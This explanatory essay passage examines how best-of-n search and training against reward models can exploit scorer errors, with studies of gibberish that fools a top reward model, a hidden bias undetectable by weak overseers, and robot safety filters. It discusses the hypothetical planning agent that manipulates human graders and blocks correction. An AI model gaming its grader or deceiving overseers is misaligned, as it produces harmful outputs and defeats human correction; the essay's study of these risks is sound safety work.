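On average, even the faulty predictions reduced violations slightly, about a fifth as much as accurate ones did. But some tasks became more dangerous. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40 percent of attempts with 5 candidates to 80 percent with 50, although it completed the task every time. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect clearly, and each percentage comes from only ten attempts, so chance may have exaggerated the change.

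They also replayed saved decisions with a stricter rule that considered only movements predicted to be safe. With misplaced objects, this rule selected 95 movements that were actually unsafe when it had 5 candidates, and 161 when it had 75. Part of this increase may come from the count leaving out decisions in which none of the 5 candidates was predicted to be safe. But a stricter rule that relies on the same predictions can't remove the remaining unsafe choices.

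### The argument that a planner will fool its grader

Some AI safety researchers expect much worse results from a system that plans. They consider an agent that evaluates every possible plan and carries out the one that a grader scores highest. Suppose the goal is to make diamonds, and the grader simulates human experts who study each plan for years and then estimate how many diamonds it will produce. Among all possible plans, there is probably one that would confuse or manipulate the experts into reporting an enormous number. The agent would find that plan and choose it over any plan that makes real diamonds.

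Giving the agent a simpler goal, such as planting flowers, doesn't remove the problem, because the weakness is in the grading. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't build agents that aim for a high grade. Such an agent searches for plans the grader will overrate, and the grader has to guard against them, which wastes effort even if the grader succeeds. They don't object to a person thinking of five ways to spend a day and picking the most appealing, since such a short list is unlikely to contain a plan that exploits a flaw in that person's judgment.

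A related argument assumes, more favorably, that people's judgments are perfect but expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict them. Because the agent can plan, it can work out which unfamiliar situations would score highest without trying them. When researchers adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score for "dog", the result usually doesn't look like a real dog, and an agent's highest-scoring plans could be just as far from what people want.

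Developers can normally correct a reward model by asking people to judge the agent's new behavior. That correction comes too late if the first bad plan does irreversible harm or stops people from correcting the model further. A penalty for unfamiliar plans could help, but it would also discourage good new ones. Supporters of this argument disagree about how hard the problem is, and some think more capable reward models might be reliable enough.

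Even a highly ranked reward model can give high scores to gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with reinforcement learning and used a fixed conversion to turn its output into gibberish. They rewarded the model when the gibberish scored highly with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The gibberish averaged 33.6 points with one conversion and 43.8 with another, compared with 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5.

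This is the same reward model that made selection safer in the experiment by Wachi and colleagues. Ordinary sampling hardly ever produces such gibberish, so choosing among 256 samples doesn't expose the flaw, but reinforcement learning does. The two results support the claim that bad outputs can score highest, and that the harm depends on whether the search can reach them. Neither involves an agent that plans to manipulate people, so that part of the argument is still a prediction.

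### Replies to the argument

Some argue that developers can't give up planning, because a system that plans will outcompete one that doesn't. Search can bring large gains, and it added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. AlphaGo Zero examined only the continuations that its network rated as promising, and the researchers who warn against maximising a grade over all plans accept this kind of limited planning. Critics question whether limited planning is safe enough, pointing out that people consider only a few ideas at a time and still fall for scams and destructive ideologies.

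Others expect better graders to solve the problem. Charitable funders improve their evaluations in response to proposals written to impress them, and developers can improve reward models in a similar way. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes an automated search for poor answers that a reward model overrates, and reports that popular reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training on such attacks makes reward models harder to exploit, and judges can prefer language models trained with the resulting reward models.

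So far, such defenses have been incomplete, as the new attacks on the retrained KataGo showed. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the nonprofit FAR.AI gave a 20 percent chance that developers will solve this problem before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, and a 35 percent chance that they never will. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The estimates were subjective, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Proof checkers are much more robust than reward models, but most goals can't be stated as theorems.

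Another reply is that search in practice is much milder than a search over all plans. Much of the evidence on best-of-n fits this; Gui and colleagues, for instance, found few declines among pools of 32 answers. But searches are getting larger. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single problem. That search had a proof checker, while a search of the same size for a persuasive business plan would have to rely on a scorer that can be wrong.

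Some methods search harder than their number of samples suggests. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes one that shows the model its earlier high-scoring answers before it writes the next one. If the reward model is wrong, answers that exploit its error make later answers more likely to exploit the same error. Because the samples aren't independent, the n-fold limit on rare outputs doesn't apply.

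Some researchers point out that language models learn mostly by imitating text, so sampling from one doesn't optimise for a grade. FAR.AI likewise judged that imitation gives a system little incentive to exploit a helper model, while training on a learned reward gives it a strong one. For example, if a model is asked for a long essay in praise of a company, sampling usually produces a reasonable essay, but a search for the 600 words that a scorer finds most favourable might return the word "good" 600 times.

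This reply is right about plain sampling, but it doesn't make added search safe. Once a developer adds best-of-n, a model that only imitates becomes part of a system that selects for high scores. The model's good behavior under sampling still helps, because bad candidates are rare, but it helps less as the search gets stronger.

### A reward model with a hidden bias

A scorer could also favor bad outputs in a way that its overseers can't detect. In an informal experiment, a researcher had a weak language model write solutions to mathematics problems and trained a classifier, built on a weak model, to recognise correct ones. Choosing the solution with the highest score often raised the share of correct solutions at first and then lowered it as n grew. The researcher then built a biased score by subtracting a little of a stronger classifier's rating:

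biased score = (1 − ε) × weak rating − ε × strong rating

The strong classifier is better at recognizing correct solutions, so subtracting its rating favors wrong solutions when the weak ratings are close, but has little effect when the weak classifier clearly prefers one. Even a small ε greatly lowered the share of correct solutions without noticeably lowering the selected solutions' weak ratings. Someone who could judge solutions only as well as the weak classifier would have seen nothing wrong.

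An example with invented numbers shows why more candidates make this worse. Suppose several solutions tie for the highest weak rating, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being correct, and a biased reward model picks a wrong solution whenever the tied group contains one. The user gets a correct answer 70 percent of the time if only one solution has the top rating, 17 percent if five tie, and 3 percent if ten tie, although the weak rating is the same in all three cases.

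The researcher introduced this bias deliberately, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how likely such a bias is. The researcher also pointed out that developers would have little reason to use an untrusted reward model if they could use a trusted one directly. The experiment still shows why the judge that checks the results has to catch errors that the scorer's overseers miss.

### Search at run time and training on the same scorer

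Developers can use a reward model to select outputs while the system is running, or to train the generator. Either can exploit the reward model's errors, but training is harder to limit and undo:

| | Best-of-n at run time | Training on the same scorer |
|---|---|---|
| How to undo it | Set n to 1 | Return to an earlier version of the model |
| Limit on rare outputs | At most n times as likely | No fixed limit |
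| Record of each choice | Developers can save every candidate and its score | The effects are hidden in the model's parameters |
| Testing before release | Developers have to test the model and the search together | Developers can sample from the finished model |

Developers who save the candidates can replay a decision with a smaller n or a different rule, as Khattar and colleagues did. If a reward model turns out to have a serious flaw, developers can also check which past choices the flaw affected.

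Choosing the best of 10 outputs can make a bad output at most ten times as likely, but these increases can compound if developers train a model to imitate its selected outputs and then repeat the process with the new model. If each round makes a certain bad output ten times as likely, its chance rises from one in a million to one in 1,000 after three rounds.

Once a model has been trained on outputs selected by search, setting n back to 1 no longer restores the original behavior, because the new model has learned to produce those outputs without search. Methods that limit departures from plain sampling also offer less protection, since plain sampling now includes the effects of earlier selection. Developers would need to keep the original model, and ideally the rejected candidates, to see what had changed.

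Training a model against a scorer also makes that scorer less useful as a test. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a helper model safer if developers use it only to evaluate the main model, because the main model gets no direct reward for fooling it. But if developers use the results to decide when to stop training or which settings to change, they still gradually favor models that do well on that particular test, much as researchers can overfit to a test set.

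Training is sometimes no riskier than search. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak quality than best-of-n, and self-play corrected AlphaGo Zero's estimates because every game had a known winner. Developers who can easily check true outcomes may therefore do better to train on them than to keep searching with a faulty scorer.

### Measurements before a larger budget

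Before raising the budget, a developer should measure quality at each budget with a judge that did not help select the outputs. This doesn't require a new set of samples for every n. Gui and colleagues use one pool of K outputs per request and calculate the result for every n up to K. If an output has rank j, counting from the lowest score, its chance of being the best of n outputs drawn from the pool is

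C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a pool has five answers which, from lowest to highest score, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. The chance of selecting a right answer is 40 percent with n = 1, 50 percent with n = 2, 40 percent with n = 3, 20 percent with n = 4 and zero with n = 5. Averaging these chances over many requests shows the n at which quality peaks.

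It also helps to compare the scorer's number with the independent judgment of the same outputs, because the score can rise when the outputs aren't improving. When a robot had to place a frying pan, the average score of the selected movements under the faulty predictions rose from 0.12 with 5 candidates to 0.20 with 75. Under accurate predictions, the same movements' scores stayed near zero, and the robot almost never completed the task.

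The highest-scoring outputs are worth checking separately, because about half of the outputs that best-of-64 selects come from the top 1 percent of scores. Scoring a sample usually costs much less than having a person judge it, so a developer can score a very large number of samples and ask people to judge mainly those at the top. This gives far more information about the outputs users will see than judging a random selection would.

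Gui and colleagues tested an audit of this kind on their 65 combinations of task and reward model. They used half of the problems to check whether the four highest-scored answers out of 32 were worse than average, and to choose a smaller budget if they were. They tested that budget on the other half. For the six combinations whose top answers were worse than average, the smaller budgets raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 answers. With three of those reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, accuracy was highest with no selection.

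Ordinary ranking accuracy, which measures how often a reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one, was almost as good at predicting which combinations needed a smaller budget. A developer who can't run a separate audit of the top scores can still learn a lot from this standard test, provided it uses the same task and generator.

Testers should also break results down by type of request. Overall averages hid the robot tasks that became more dangerous, and step-level beam search lowered accuracy on easy mathematics problems while raising it on harder ones. Hard requests need particular attention when a system resamples, because most accepted answers to them may be wrong. Tests should also include requests from people trying to get harmful answers, since ordinary requests may give a safety filter few chances to fail.

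A good result applies only to the search method and budgets that the developer tested. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. Wachi and colleagues' theory covers only independent samples. They suggest that tree search, and agents that revise their work in response to scores, may amplify a filter's errors more, but they have not measured this.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a fixed limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI, because they can't know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. This is too pessimistic for best-of-n on familiar tasks, where developers can use a pool of judged outputs to find the point beyond which more search makes outputs worse. The argument is stronger for agents that plan and act in new situations, where developers may have no comparable outputs to judge and a single bad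 plan could do lasting harm.
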